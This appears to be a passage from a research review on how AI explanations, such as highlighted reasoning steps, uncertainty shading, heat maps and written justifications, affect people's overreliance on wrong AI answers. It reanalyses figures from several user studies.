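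The credits reflect the chance of a correct answer as well as saved effort, because the maze participants earned bonuses for correct answers. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time with a bare suggestion and 95% of the time with a highlight. The bare suggestion brings them 70 credits on average, and the highlight at an offer of 75 brings 71.25. They should take the highlight even if they don't mind the effort of thinking. Westbrook and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants that their pay depended on keeping up their effort and not on their score. In the cost-benefit view, a better chance of being right is also a reason to value an explanation, so the maze results still fit that view, but we can't tell from them how much of the value comes from saved effort.

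People can also value an explanation that doesn't help them catch errors. They gave up credits for highlights on medium mazes, where the first study found no clear reduction in overreliance. They may have valued the highlights because the AI was usually right and the highlights let them confirm its correct answers faster.

### Real explanations have faults of their own

In these studies, right exits always came with an open route and wrong exits always with a blocked one. Suppose instead that an AI suggests 80 right exits and 20 wrong ones, and draws blocked routes to all of the wrong exits and 10% of the right ones. A user who rejects all 28 suggestions with blocked routes catches all 20 errors, but also rejects 8 right answers.

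A more serious problem is that an explanation for a wrong answer can be convincing. This could not happen in these mazes, because a wrong exit has no open route, but it can happen in most other tasks. For example, the argument for a wrong answer to a legal question may be short, clear and free of contradictions, and then a format that is easier to read won't reveal the error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues list many settings where their results may not hold, including open-ended writing and high-stakes decisions. They also mention clinicians in another study who had no time to look at explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In the Stanford HAI article, lead author Helena Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

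### Two studies with Wikipedia passages

Before the maze experiments, the researchers preregistered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. There did not appear to be a large effect, so the researchers stopped well short of the planned number of participants. They don't report the values because they stopped early.

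The researchers suggest that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because people skimmed for key words. In one study, 17 people had the hard version without highlights, and at least 7 of them mentioned skimming, scanning or searching when asked how they had used the AI. In the other study, at least 17 of 57 did. The researchers also say that their original hypotheses wrongly assumed that an explanation adds work on an easy task. They later decided that it just doesn't save any.

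The skimming explanation is plausible, since a highlight saves little time for someone who can find the passage in a few seconds. But it was proposed after the results were known, and a study that stops early can easily miss a moderate effect. Another possible reason is that a highlighted answer doesn't show an error the way a maze path that crosses a wall does. If the question asks when a bridge opened and the AI highlights the year construction began, the highlighted year doesn't look wrong, so the user still has to read the sentence around it.

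The positive results come from a maze task that the team adopted after finding no large effect with a text task. Researchers often change a task that doesn't suit their question, and the team preregistered four of the five maze studies. But the abandoned text task is more realistic for people who use AI mainly to answer questions about documents.

### Showing part of an explanation

If easier checking reduces overreliance, leaving out part of an explanation should increase it. But a gap might instead reduce overreliance by making people think, much as cognitive forcing does. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both, an AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial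 explanation or a full one.

Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

The cost-benefit view predicts this order if a full explanation leaves the user the least work and a partial one leaves some of it. But a long, complete explanation could be more tiring to check than a short extract, and then the same view would predict that the extract works better. If the main benefit came from leaving a gap for the user to fill, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones.

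The maze highlight that stopped at the wall was a different kind of partial explanation. Its line broke off only when the AI was wrong, so a gap showed that there was an error. If a gap appears whether or not the AI is right, it doesn't reveal errors, and the user has to work out the missing part.

The two sets of experiments gave different results on who benefits. In the partial-explanation experiments, people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thought, gained more from explanations. On the hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear link between this trait and the effect of highlights (0.35, interval −0.76 to 1.49). An exploratory analysis of the medium mazes suggested that highlights made less difference for people who scored higher on the trait. One untested possibility is that people who enjoy thinking solve a medium maze with or without help, but on other tasks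 are more likely to make the effort to use the explanation.

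## Does faster checking catch more errors? Highlights in language-model answers

The drawn route helped people in the maze experiments because a wrong exit left a visible fault on the line. Most language-model answers show no such fault when they are wrong. An interface can still highlight the facts that an answer uses, so readers can see more quickly where a number or a name came from. When Nguyen and colleagues tested this, students decided faster but accepted more wrong answers.

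### How Highlighted Chain of Thought works

Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT) gives a fact in the question and the phrase that uses it in the answer the same colour. A prompt with eight worked examples and a short instruction gets the model to write numbered tags around both phrases, and a small program turns the tags into colours. For example, if a question asks how far someone travels in 2.5 hours at 20 km/hr, "20 km/hr" has one colour in both the question and the solution, and "2.5 hr" has another.

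Nguyen and colleagues tagged examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it. For a new question, the model does the tagging and can miss key facts.

The tags also make the models somewhat more accurate. Across five models, the average gain ranged from 2 percentage points on long, hard questions to 11 points on trick puzzles and maths problems with an added condition. Models often overlook such conditions, and tagging them seems to help. Only part of the gain depends on tagging the right phrases. When the researchers moved the tags in the example solutions to random phrases, accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with proper HoT but still 1.2 points higher than with an ordinary chain of thought. The model generates the tags itself, so a coloured phrase doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

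### Faster decisions, more wrong answers accepted

In the user study, 63 undergraduate and graduate students judged whether language models' answers were right. The questions were arithmetic word problems and questions about a passage that often involve counting. The researchers picked 60 right and 60 wrong HoT responses and made a plain copy of each by removing the tags. Each student was randomly assigned to see either coloured or plain responses, and judged ten of them without scratch paper, with up to two minutes for each.

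| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Right answers recognised as right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 27.79% | 45.17% |

Highlights cut the time students spent on answers by about 24% and raised overreliance by 17 points. People can finish sooner because each step takes less effort to check or because they check fewer steps. If highlights had only made each step easier to check, the students should have caught at least as many errors as before. They caught fewer, so they probably skipped some of the checking. The shorter time therefore doesn't show that checking became easier, and the results don't necessarily contradict the cost-benefit view, which predicts that people accept fewer wrong answers when checking takes less effort.

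Some of the wrong answers that students accepted suggest what they skipped. In one, a passage describes an American football kicker scoring field goals from 46, 19 and 37 yards in the last quarter. The model tagged the first two, missed the third and answered "two". In another, the model took the right numbers from the question but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In a third, the model correctly calculated that a youth club would pay ¥84 towards a festival, but did not subtract it from the money still needed.

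In all three cases the coloured phrases match the question. The fault is an untagged fact, a bad multiplication or a missing step, and the colour doesn't reveal any of these. Similarly, the highlights in the stopped Wikipedia studies didn't show whether a marked answer was wrong.

The persuasion view fits the result better. Matching colours make a solution look careful, and the students may have taken that as a sign that it was right. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the format "may create a false sense of reliability". But they did not ask the students how accurate they thought the model was, so the study can't show whether the colours changed that belief.

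### How far to trust the figures

Students varied widely in how they handled wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 30 points in the highlights group and 22 in the group without them. The paper doesn't report group sizes, but if the groups were about equal, a rough 95% interval for the increase in overreliance is 4 to 30 points. The interval for the 5.66-point improvement on right answers is about −6 to 18, which includes zero, so the evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

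The scoring rules may also have favoured the plain text on wrong answers. If a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect" because the student had failed to verify the answer. The plain-text group was slower and probably ran out of time more often. Each time-out counted as a caught error if the answer was wrong and as a mistaken rejection if it was right, which matches the reported pattern.

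Suppose both groups accept 86% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones when they finish, and that time runs out on 2% of the highlighted answers and 10% of the plain ones. The highlight group would then recognise 84% of right answers and the plain-text group 77%, close to the real figures. But they would recognise 55% and 59% of wrong answers, a gap of 4 points instead of the actual 17. To produce the whole gap, the plain-text group would have had to run out of time on about 40% of wrong answers. That seems like a lot for a group that averaged 62 seconds, but it is possible, since the paper doesn't report time-outs.

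The models tested are also old. Nguyen and colleagues published the final version of the paper in 2026, but they tested HoT on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, which all date from 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school arithmetic. Their remaining errors may be harder to spot with or without highlights, and we can't tell from the study whether highlights would do more or less harm in these models' answers.

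### When highlights improve overall accuracy

Half the answers in the study were wrong, which is far more than most users meet. If a model is right a share m of the time, a user's expected judging accuracy is

0.8448m + 0.5483(1 − m) with highlights, and

0.7882m + 0.7221(1 − m) without them.

Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to estimate how well users would judge answers on 17 tasks, and find an average advantage of 3.3 points for HoT. The exception is SpartQA, a set of questions about the positions of shapes, where highlights lowered the estimate by about 2 points. The models answered only 47% to 72% of these questions correctly. Part of the average advantage comes from HoT's more accurate answers. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that students would judge answers on all 17 tasks as well as they did on the two in the study.

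The paper doesn't work out the break-even point for a model that is equally accurate in both formats, but it follows from setting the two expressions equal:

0.0566m = 0.1738(1 − m), so m = 0.1738 / 0.2304, or about 75.4%.

Highlights therefore raise overall judging accuracy only if the model is right more than about three quarters of the time. This threshold depends on the 5.66-point gain on right answers, which is uncertain. If the true gain were zero, highlights would lower judging accuracy for any model that makes mistakes.

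Take a model that is right 95% of the time, and 1,000 of its answers.

| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers let through (of 50) | 14 | 23 |
| Right answers rejected (of 950) | 201 | 147 |
| Answers judged correctly | 785 | 830 |
| Time spent | 17.3 hours | 13.1 hours |

With highlights, readers accept about 9 more wrong answers but reject about 54 fewer right ones. Highlights are therefore worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, though the time saved would raise that limit a little. A student checking homework may lose one mark by accepting an error and a few minutes by rejecting a right answer. For a pharmacist checking doses, one accepted error could do more harm than hundreds of mistaken rejections.

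Overall accuracy is a strange goal here, because someone who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would judge 950 correctly. Checking with highlights is more accurate than both checking plain text and accepting everything only when the model is right between 75.4% and about 78% of the time. Below that range, checking plain text is the most accurate option, and above it, accepting everything is. The reason to check at all above that range is that missed errors matter more than mistaken rejections, and the plain-text group missed fewer errors.

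### Seeing less or accepting more

The students who saw highlights might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might have become more willing to say "right". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates these possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the student an impression of how likely it is to be right. These impressions vary, but right answers seem more likely to be right on average. The student accepts an answer if the impression passes some threshold.

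Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. If H is the share of right answers that users accept, F is the share of wrong answers that they accept, and z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The published averages for the two groups give

- plain text: z(0.7882) − z(0.2779) = 0.800 + 0.589, or about 1.39
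- highlights: z(0.8448) − z(0.4517) = 1.014 + 0.121, or about 1.14.

The threshold is −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Zero means that users don't lean either way, and a negative value means that they lean towards accepting. The threshold falls from about −0.11 with plain text to −0.45 with highlights.

If the students had become more willing to accept answers without losing sensitivity, they would have accepted 35% of wrong answers while accepting 84% of right ones. They accepted 45% of wrong answers. Taken at face value, a little under half of the rise in overreliance comes from the lower threshold for accepting answers and the rest from lower sensitivity.

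The loss of sensitivity is less certain. A rough calculation from the spread between students puts the standard error at about 0.29, which is larger than the fall of 0.25, so the fall could easily be due to chance. When people use different thresholds, averaging over a group also makes sensitivity look lower than it is, and students in the highlight group varied more in how they treated wrong answers. A proper analysis would calculate both quantities for each student. Still, there is no sign that the highlights made students better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

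Guo and colleagues separate relying too much from failing to tell right from wrong in a different way. Their framework uses four scores:

- R∅, the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgement
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who follows whichever is more likely to be right in each case
- R_m, the best score for someone who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did
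- B, the real person's score.

Reliance loss, (R − R_m) / (R − R∅), is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (R_m − B) / (R − R∅), is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

The framework requires knowing what people would have answered without the AI, and the students never gave their own answers. But the same idea applies to the choice between accepting and rejecting the model's answer. Half the answers were right, so the ideal student accepts only those and scores 100%, while a student who accepts everything scores 50%.

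| | Plain text | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers accepted | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| Best possible score at that share | 96.7% | 85.2% |
| Actual score | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Points lost by accepting too many | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Points lost by accepting the wrong ones | 21.2 | 15.5 |

Dividing by the 50 points between the baseline and the ideal gives a reliance loss of 0.07 for plain text and 0.30 for highlights, and a discrimination loss of 0.42 for plain text and 0.31 for highlights. By this method, the highlights did harm only by making students accept too many answers, and students seem to have become better at choosing which ones to accept.

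The apparent improvement comes from how the method divides the loss. Someone who accepts every answer has a sensitivity of zero, since they treat right and wrong answers alike, but they have no discrimination loss, because nobody who accepts everything can do better. Both methods show that highlights made the students more likely to accept answers, and this result also has stronger statistical support.

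The distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss matters for choosing a remedy. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues found that reliance loss was similar whether people saw heatmaps of influential words or a statement of the AI's accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Asking people for their own prediction first reduced reliance loss and slightly increased discrimination loss. Cognitive forcing had a similar effect in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, where people rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

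### Highlights that mark doubt

An interface can also colour the parts of an answer that are likely to be wrong. These uncertainty highlights are the nearest practical equivalent of the maze line that turned blue at a wall. With the blue line, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Unlike that line, which was always correct, software that looks for errors in text is sometimes wrong.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested such highlights on answers about invented company documents. The researchers planted up to two faults in each answer, one statement that contradicted the documents and one that the documents didn't support. Twelve people answered quiz questions about the documents while looking at the AI's answer, and could open the documents with a click. They got 78.1% of the questions right with no highlights and 84.4%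 when one colour marked suspicious sentences. With separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences, they got 87.5%, though the gain over one colour could be chance. Written reasons for each mark brought no further measured gain (86.9%), but people ranked that version most useful.

These highlights were unusually accurate. GPT-5, which placed them, flagged all 104 sentences labelled as faulty and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. GPT-5 had also written the material, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In a follow-up, the researchers swapped the labels on 10 of 20 answers. People scored 78.6% on those and 90.0% on the others. The two sets contained different questions, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty, but 78.6% is about what people scored without highlights.

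Highlights based on a model's own confidence did worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and showed them a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw red shading behind words the model had given a low probability. For a word with a probability of 0.6, for example, the interface showed an uncertainty of 40%.

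People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time with the shading and 67.4% without it, although the shading was meant to make them more careful. Agreement with right answers rose by about 6 points. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3% in the paper's text, but from 47.2% to 58.3% in its table. Accuracy barely changed, at 64.8% with shading and 65.7% without.

The probability of a word is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "often", "usually" and "typically" even when nearly all its likely answers state the same fact, and the interface will shade whichever word appears. A model can also assign high probability to the words of a false claim, which then stay white. Some participants used the shading to decide where to look, while others called it "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about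 the answer as a whole, perhaps because most of the words had little or no red.

A ranked list of doubtful phrases can save people a lot of searching. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people read long AI-written texts and made exactly five checks on each. When every sentence was labelled as low, medium or high confidence, an average of 1.75 checks were on statements that contained no error. With U-Lens, which highlights specific doubtful phrases, ranks them and explains what might be wrong, the average was 0.13. The task took 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the labels. People's verdicts on the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group.

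These results suggest distinguishing the effort of finding a suspicious statement from the effort of checking whether it is true. U-Lens greatly reduced the first, but it only cut the time for a Wikipedia check from about four minutes to about three. Highlighting a path in a maze reduces both, because a user who sees the line meet a wall has both found the error and confirmed it.

### What people make of the unmarked text

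HoT's colours can lend credibility to the phrases they mark, whereas uncertainty highlights can lend it to the text they leave unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that users may assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. One of Mei and colleagues' participants said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Unmarked text can still contain errors, because methods that look for disagreement between a model's repeated answers tend to miss the false claims that the model makes most consistently.

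How much this matters depends on how many errors the software misses. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test set in which people had labelled the faulty phrases in AI-written text, a prompted language model found at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 labelled phrases (74.9%). A second model classified 64% of the misses as mistakes by the human labellers. If that classification is right, and the phrases the first model found were all real faults, the first model found about 89% of the real faults.

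Suppose a careful reader without highlights catches 72% of errors, like the plain-text group in the HoT study. With uncertainty highlights, the same reader checks only the marked phrases and catches 90% of the errors in them (an invented figure). If the software marks 89% of all errors, the reader catches 0.89 × 0.90, or 80%. If it marks 75%, the reader catches only 68%. This reader catches more errors with highlights only if the software marks more than 80% of them. A reader who also reads the unmarked text would catch more errors even with weaker software, but would save less time.

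Nguyen and colleagues explored combining marks of support with marks of doubt. They had a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate how important each HoT tag was and how well it matched its partner in the question, so that the interface could show weak tags in a paler colour. The model gave a low rating to 13.8% of the tags in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. If the answering model is right 95% of the time and right and wrong answers have equally many tags, only about one pale tag in nine would belong to a wrong answer, so users might soon learn to ignore pale tags. The fog-bank solution with the bad multiplication might not get a pale tag, since its facts were important and matched the question. The researchers have not tested the paler tags on users.

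Kim and colleagues propose highlighting places where a response contradicts itself, because people in their experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. These highlights would be closer to the line through the wall than the others are, because readers could check them without trusting the software that marked them. For example, if an interface coloured "more than two thirds of South America's population" and "213 million out of about 430 million", a reader could see that both can't be true. Highlighting contradictions wouldn't help readers catch wrong answers that are consistent, and Kim and colleagues have only suggested the idea, so its effect on overreliance is unknown.

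## Do written explanations raise reliance more than highlights?

If people accept more wrong answers when an AI gives written reasons than when it highlights something, the text may have persuaded them, or the highlights may have helped them spot errors while the text made no difference. If the text persuaded them, they would also accept more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. On the hard mazes, the written paths had no clear effect compared with the AI's suggestion alone. But a written maze path is only a list of turns, and reasons for a diagnosis or a news verdict can be far more convincing. An experiment on such tasks needs people to judge answers with text, with highlights and with neither to separate the two possibilities.

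### Chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, ran such an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with only the suggestion, 20 with a heat map (an attribution highlight), 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

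Participants believed they were using four different AIs, although one model made all the predictions. It had learned to write explanations from real radiology reports, and it wrote each one to fit the finding it had already predicted. It therefore explained wrong findings in the same professional style as correct ones.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% of the time on average in the other three conditions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with both text and map, and 6.2 points lower than with the map alone. Participants in each condition made about 510 decisions on wrong suggestions, so 7.3 points is about 37 extra mistakes, or one for every two or three participants.

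Someone who accepted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would agree with this AI 70% of the time, so participants did not agree too often overall, even with written explanations. But some of the suggestions they accepted were wrong. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

These figures compare text with maps, so they don't show that text made people accept more wrong suggestions than no explanation would have. Kayser and colleagues report a clear increase over showing the suggestion alone only when the AI was wrong and its explanation was good.

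Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the finding was right, so a wrong finding can have a good explanation. For example, the AI might wrongly suggest pneumonia but correctly describe a cloudy patch that pneumonia could cause. Splitting the ratings in the middle gives four combinations of right or wrong findings with good or poor explanations.

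| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | Revealing: the poor reasons may expose the error | Misleading: true observations support a wrong finding |
| AI right | Confusing: the poor reasons may lead users to reject a right finding | Convincing: true observations support a right finding |

In the misleading cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they had the text than when they had no explanation. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe the same dilemma in question answering, where a helpful explanation can lower people's performance if it supports a wrong prediction. In the confusing cases, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text alone than with the map alone and 5.7 points higher than with both, because participants accepted the right finding despite the poor reasons. In general, the quality of the text affected their decisions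 less than the quality of the map did.

Text and map together worked best in the revealing and convincing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. Participants were right about 84% of the time with both, 79% with the map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone, as calculated from the published differences. This benefit remained significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, while some other effects did not. But a doctor can't choose to see only these cases, and the misleading and confusing ones offset much of the gain.

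A heat map can make an error more visible by highlighting a part of the chest where the suggested disease would not appear, although it doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right or wrong. A doctor can compare the highlighted area with the X-ray at a glance, but has to match a sentence about a shadow at the base of the lung with the image first. Participants' ratings support this idea for maps shown alone. When they correctly disagreed with the AI, they found a map more useful the worse the radiologists had rated it. This pattern did not appear when they saw text and map together, so it is less clear why adding a map to the text helped.

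Beliefs about the AI's accuracy may also have affected reliance. Participants estimated afterwards that the AI with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two AIs were equally accurate. On the cost-benefit view, people who think an AI is more accurate have less reason to check it. However, participants may also have rated the text AI highly because they had agreed with it so often.

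They spent 42.8 seconds on an image with text, 39.6 with a map and 36.0 with neither, so they did not accept the AI's findings in haste. They ranked the text AI first and the map AI last, below the one with no explanation. If a hospital let its staff choose, they would probably pick text alone, the format with which participants made the most mistakes when the AI's advice was wrong.

### Tutors' praise and students' records

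Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared written explanations and highlights on a task with less at stake. They showed 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers a tutor's reply to a student and asked whether it was effective praise, meaning specific and about effort rather than talent. GPT-4's verdicts, which participants saw, were right 80% of the time. In some conditions GPT-4 also gave written reasons, highlighted the phrases it labeled as good praise, or did both. The table averages the results for tutors and online workers.

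| What participants saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% | 6.4 seconds |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% | 11.8 seconds |
| Verdict and text | 77% | 14% | 74% | 11.1 seconds |
| Verdict, highlights and text | 78% | 12% | 75% | 12.0 seconds |

People working without the AI made the same mistakes as the AI 53% of the time, so much of the agreement in the table isn't due to its influence. Still, compared with the verdict alone, written explanations raised overreliance by about 6 points and lowered underreliance by 3 or 4, while highlights had no significant effect on either. The written explanations seem to have persuaded people, since they made them more willing to accept the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong. The effect was largest for the tutors, who accepted 66% of wrong verdicts when they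 saw only the verdict and 75% when they also saw a written explanation. The online workers' figure rose from 76% to 80%.

Effort is a poor explanation here, because participants spent slightly longer with highlights than with text. Adding a map had reduced overreliance with the X-rays, but adding highlights to the text did not, possibly because GPT-4 generated the highlights along with the text, so the two would rarely conflict. Also, three out of four wrong verdicts dismissed good praise, and a highlight of good phrases may have had little to mark in those cases.

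In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) tried to give the same information in each format. Participants used a table of data about a university student, such as grades and debts, to predict whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The explanation showed how much each item had counted towards the AI's prediction, as coloured highlights on the table, a bar chart or text. The analysis covered 283 people, including a group that saw no explanation.

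When the AI disagreed with them, written explanations multiplied people's odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7), and bar charts multiplied them by 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7). Highlights had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.5, 0.6 to 3.4). Bar charts had a similar effect to written explanations, which suggests that something other than wording may matter, such as having a separate display to study.

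The estimate for text applies to people with no experience of AI. For people with some experience, the published coefficients imply an odds ratio of only about 1.8. Inexperienced people who saw text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell whether the AI was right.

The formats are hard to compare directly because Spillner and colleagues tested them in separate rounds, with different AIs, and did not assign people to the rounds at random. The first round tested highlights with suggestions the researchers had scripted, and the second tested text and bar charts with a working model.

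In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling readers to pick the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. This may not show how people read explanations when their decision depends on them, because on that task every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Across all tasks, people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own answer as when it didn't.

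### When the text contains evidence

The written reasons for the X-rays and the tutors' praise were about material the participant could already see. An AI that answers a factual question can instead show a passage that the user has never seen. In an early experiment of this kind, *QED* (2020), raters saw a question, a passage and a proposed answer. Highlights linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that referred to the same things.

 

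In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the resulting gain in accuracy marginal and note that the AI gave raters no confidence score to compare with the highlights.

A larger test had 75 online workers in each of seven conditions. Each worker accepted or rejected an AI's answers to 40 questions that people had typed into Google. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, while rejecting an answer had no effect on pay. Some workers heard the answers from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen.

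Workers judged the AI's answer correctly 57.2% of the time when they heard only the answer, and 68.1% when they also heard the AI's confidence. Adding the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer raised this to 75.6%. With a whole paragraph, accuracy was 70.4% for listeners and 77.6% for readers. Both groups got the same words, but readers could skim the paragraph or go back to a line, while listeners had to follow it for 30 to 40 seconds. This is good evidence that effort matters even when the information stays the same.

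The passages also lowered overreliance, so written explanations don't always raise reliance on wrong answers. Workers accepted 40% of wrong answers when they heard only the confidence score, 34% when they also heard the sentence, and 30% when they read the paragraph. González and colleagues suggest that their explanations worked because they gave people new knowledge, whereas highlights on a film review mark words the reader can already see. They had removed questions where the AI was right but its passage didn't support the answer, which made the passages more dependable than they would be in practice.

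Of the remaining mistakes, 60% to 65% came from passages that sounded relevant but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence that identified him only as a Portuguese priest and friar. In another 30% to 35% of errors, the passage shared words with the question. Many workers accepted that baseball's National League has 30 teams, although the quoted sentence gave 30 as the total for two leagues with 15 teams each.

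### Written reasons in place of the documents

A written explanation can also keep users from looking at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check in *Show me the evidence*. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two source documents that opened with one click. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. One group got no further explanation, one got a justification of the verdict, and one got an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research".

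| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Justification | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Account of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. But people who got written reasons were much less likely to open all the documents, which suggests that the reasons partly replaced checking.

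People who saw a justification may have been sensible to read fewer documents. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the justification quoted a document saying that a good site "could generate it in three years or less". A reader who trusts the quotation has already seen the most important part of the document. People also used right verdicts more often than wrong ones by almost the same margin with a justification (36.6 points) as with no explanation (37.3), so reading fewer documents did not noticeably make them worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

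Because the AI selects the quotations, it can leave out a sentence that contradicts its verdict, and a reader who skips the document won't find out. Warren and colleagues warn about this cherry-picking, though their documents were short enough for people to catch some of it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people given the passages and a wrong explanation seemed to do worse than people given only the passages.

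The study is also too small to rule out a modest rise in overreliance. Each group made fewer than 300 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the 4-point difference between a justification and no explanation has a margin of error of about 8 points. An increase as large as the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment could easily go undetected. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* has the same limitation. People overrode 40% of wrong advice without explanations, and the confidence interval includes a drop to about 32% with them.

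Warren and colleagues' participants could also be cautious without any extra effort, since they could choose "do more research" without doing any, while the doctors had to commit to a judgement about the X-ray. When the researchers first tried out the task, they asked people whether each claim was true or false, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would take notice of the AI.

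Easy access to the documents probably mattered as well. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were links to outside websites, people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks differed in other ways, but opening a document beside the answer takes less effort than visiting a separate website.

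### Rearranging the steps

If written reasons are hard to check because they come as a block of prose, a better layout might help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026). Each of 125 undergraduates judged ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats and named the faulty step in any solution that seemed wrong.

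The first format was an ordinary chain of thought in plain text. The second showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth. The third presented the steps as lines of simplified computer code, and the fourth as a diagram with arrows connecting the quantities. The last three also had a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
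|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have judged 90% correctly, more than any group did. The first column could therefore reflect greater suspicion as well as better checking. The second column is more convincing, because a student who guessed among four to seven steps would find the faulty one only 14% to 25% of the time. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can't show whether the new formats led students to reject more correct answers.

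No two formats differed significantly in time. The new layouts seem to have made users' checks more accurate but not shorter. In the earlier inequality, this raises q, the user's accuracy after checking, and leaves c, the effort of checking, about the same. The paper prints the same test statistics for all three outcomes. At least two of these sets must be misprints, so the exact significance levels are doubtful.

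The result contrasts with Highlighted Chain of Thought, where coloured facts led students to accept more wrong answers. Both studies used colour, so it can't be the decisive difference. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students had to look for a faulty step, had no time limit and soon learned that most solutions were wrong. The formats also showed the intermediate results and how one led to the next, where many of the planted errors were. The colours in Highlighted Chain of Thought only connected the answer to facts in the question.

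### Effort, information and tone

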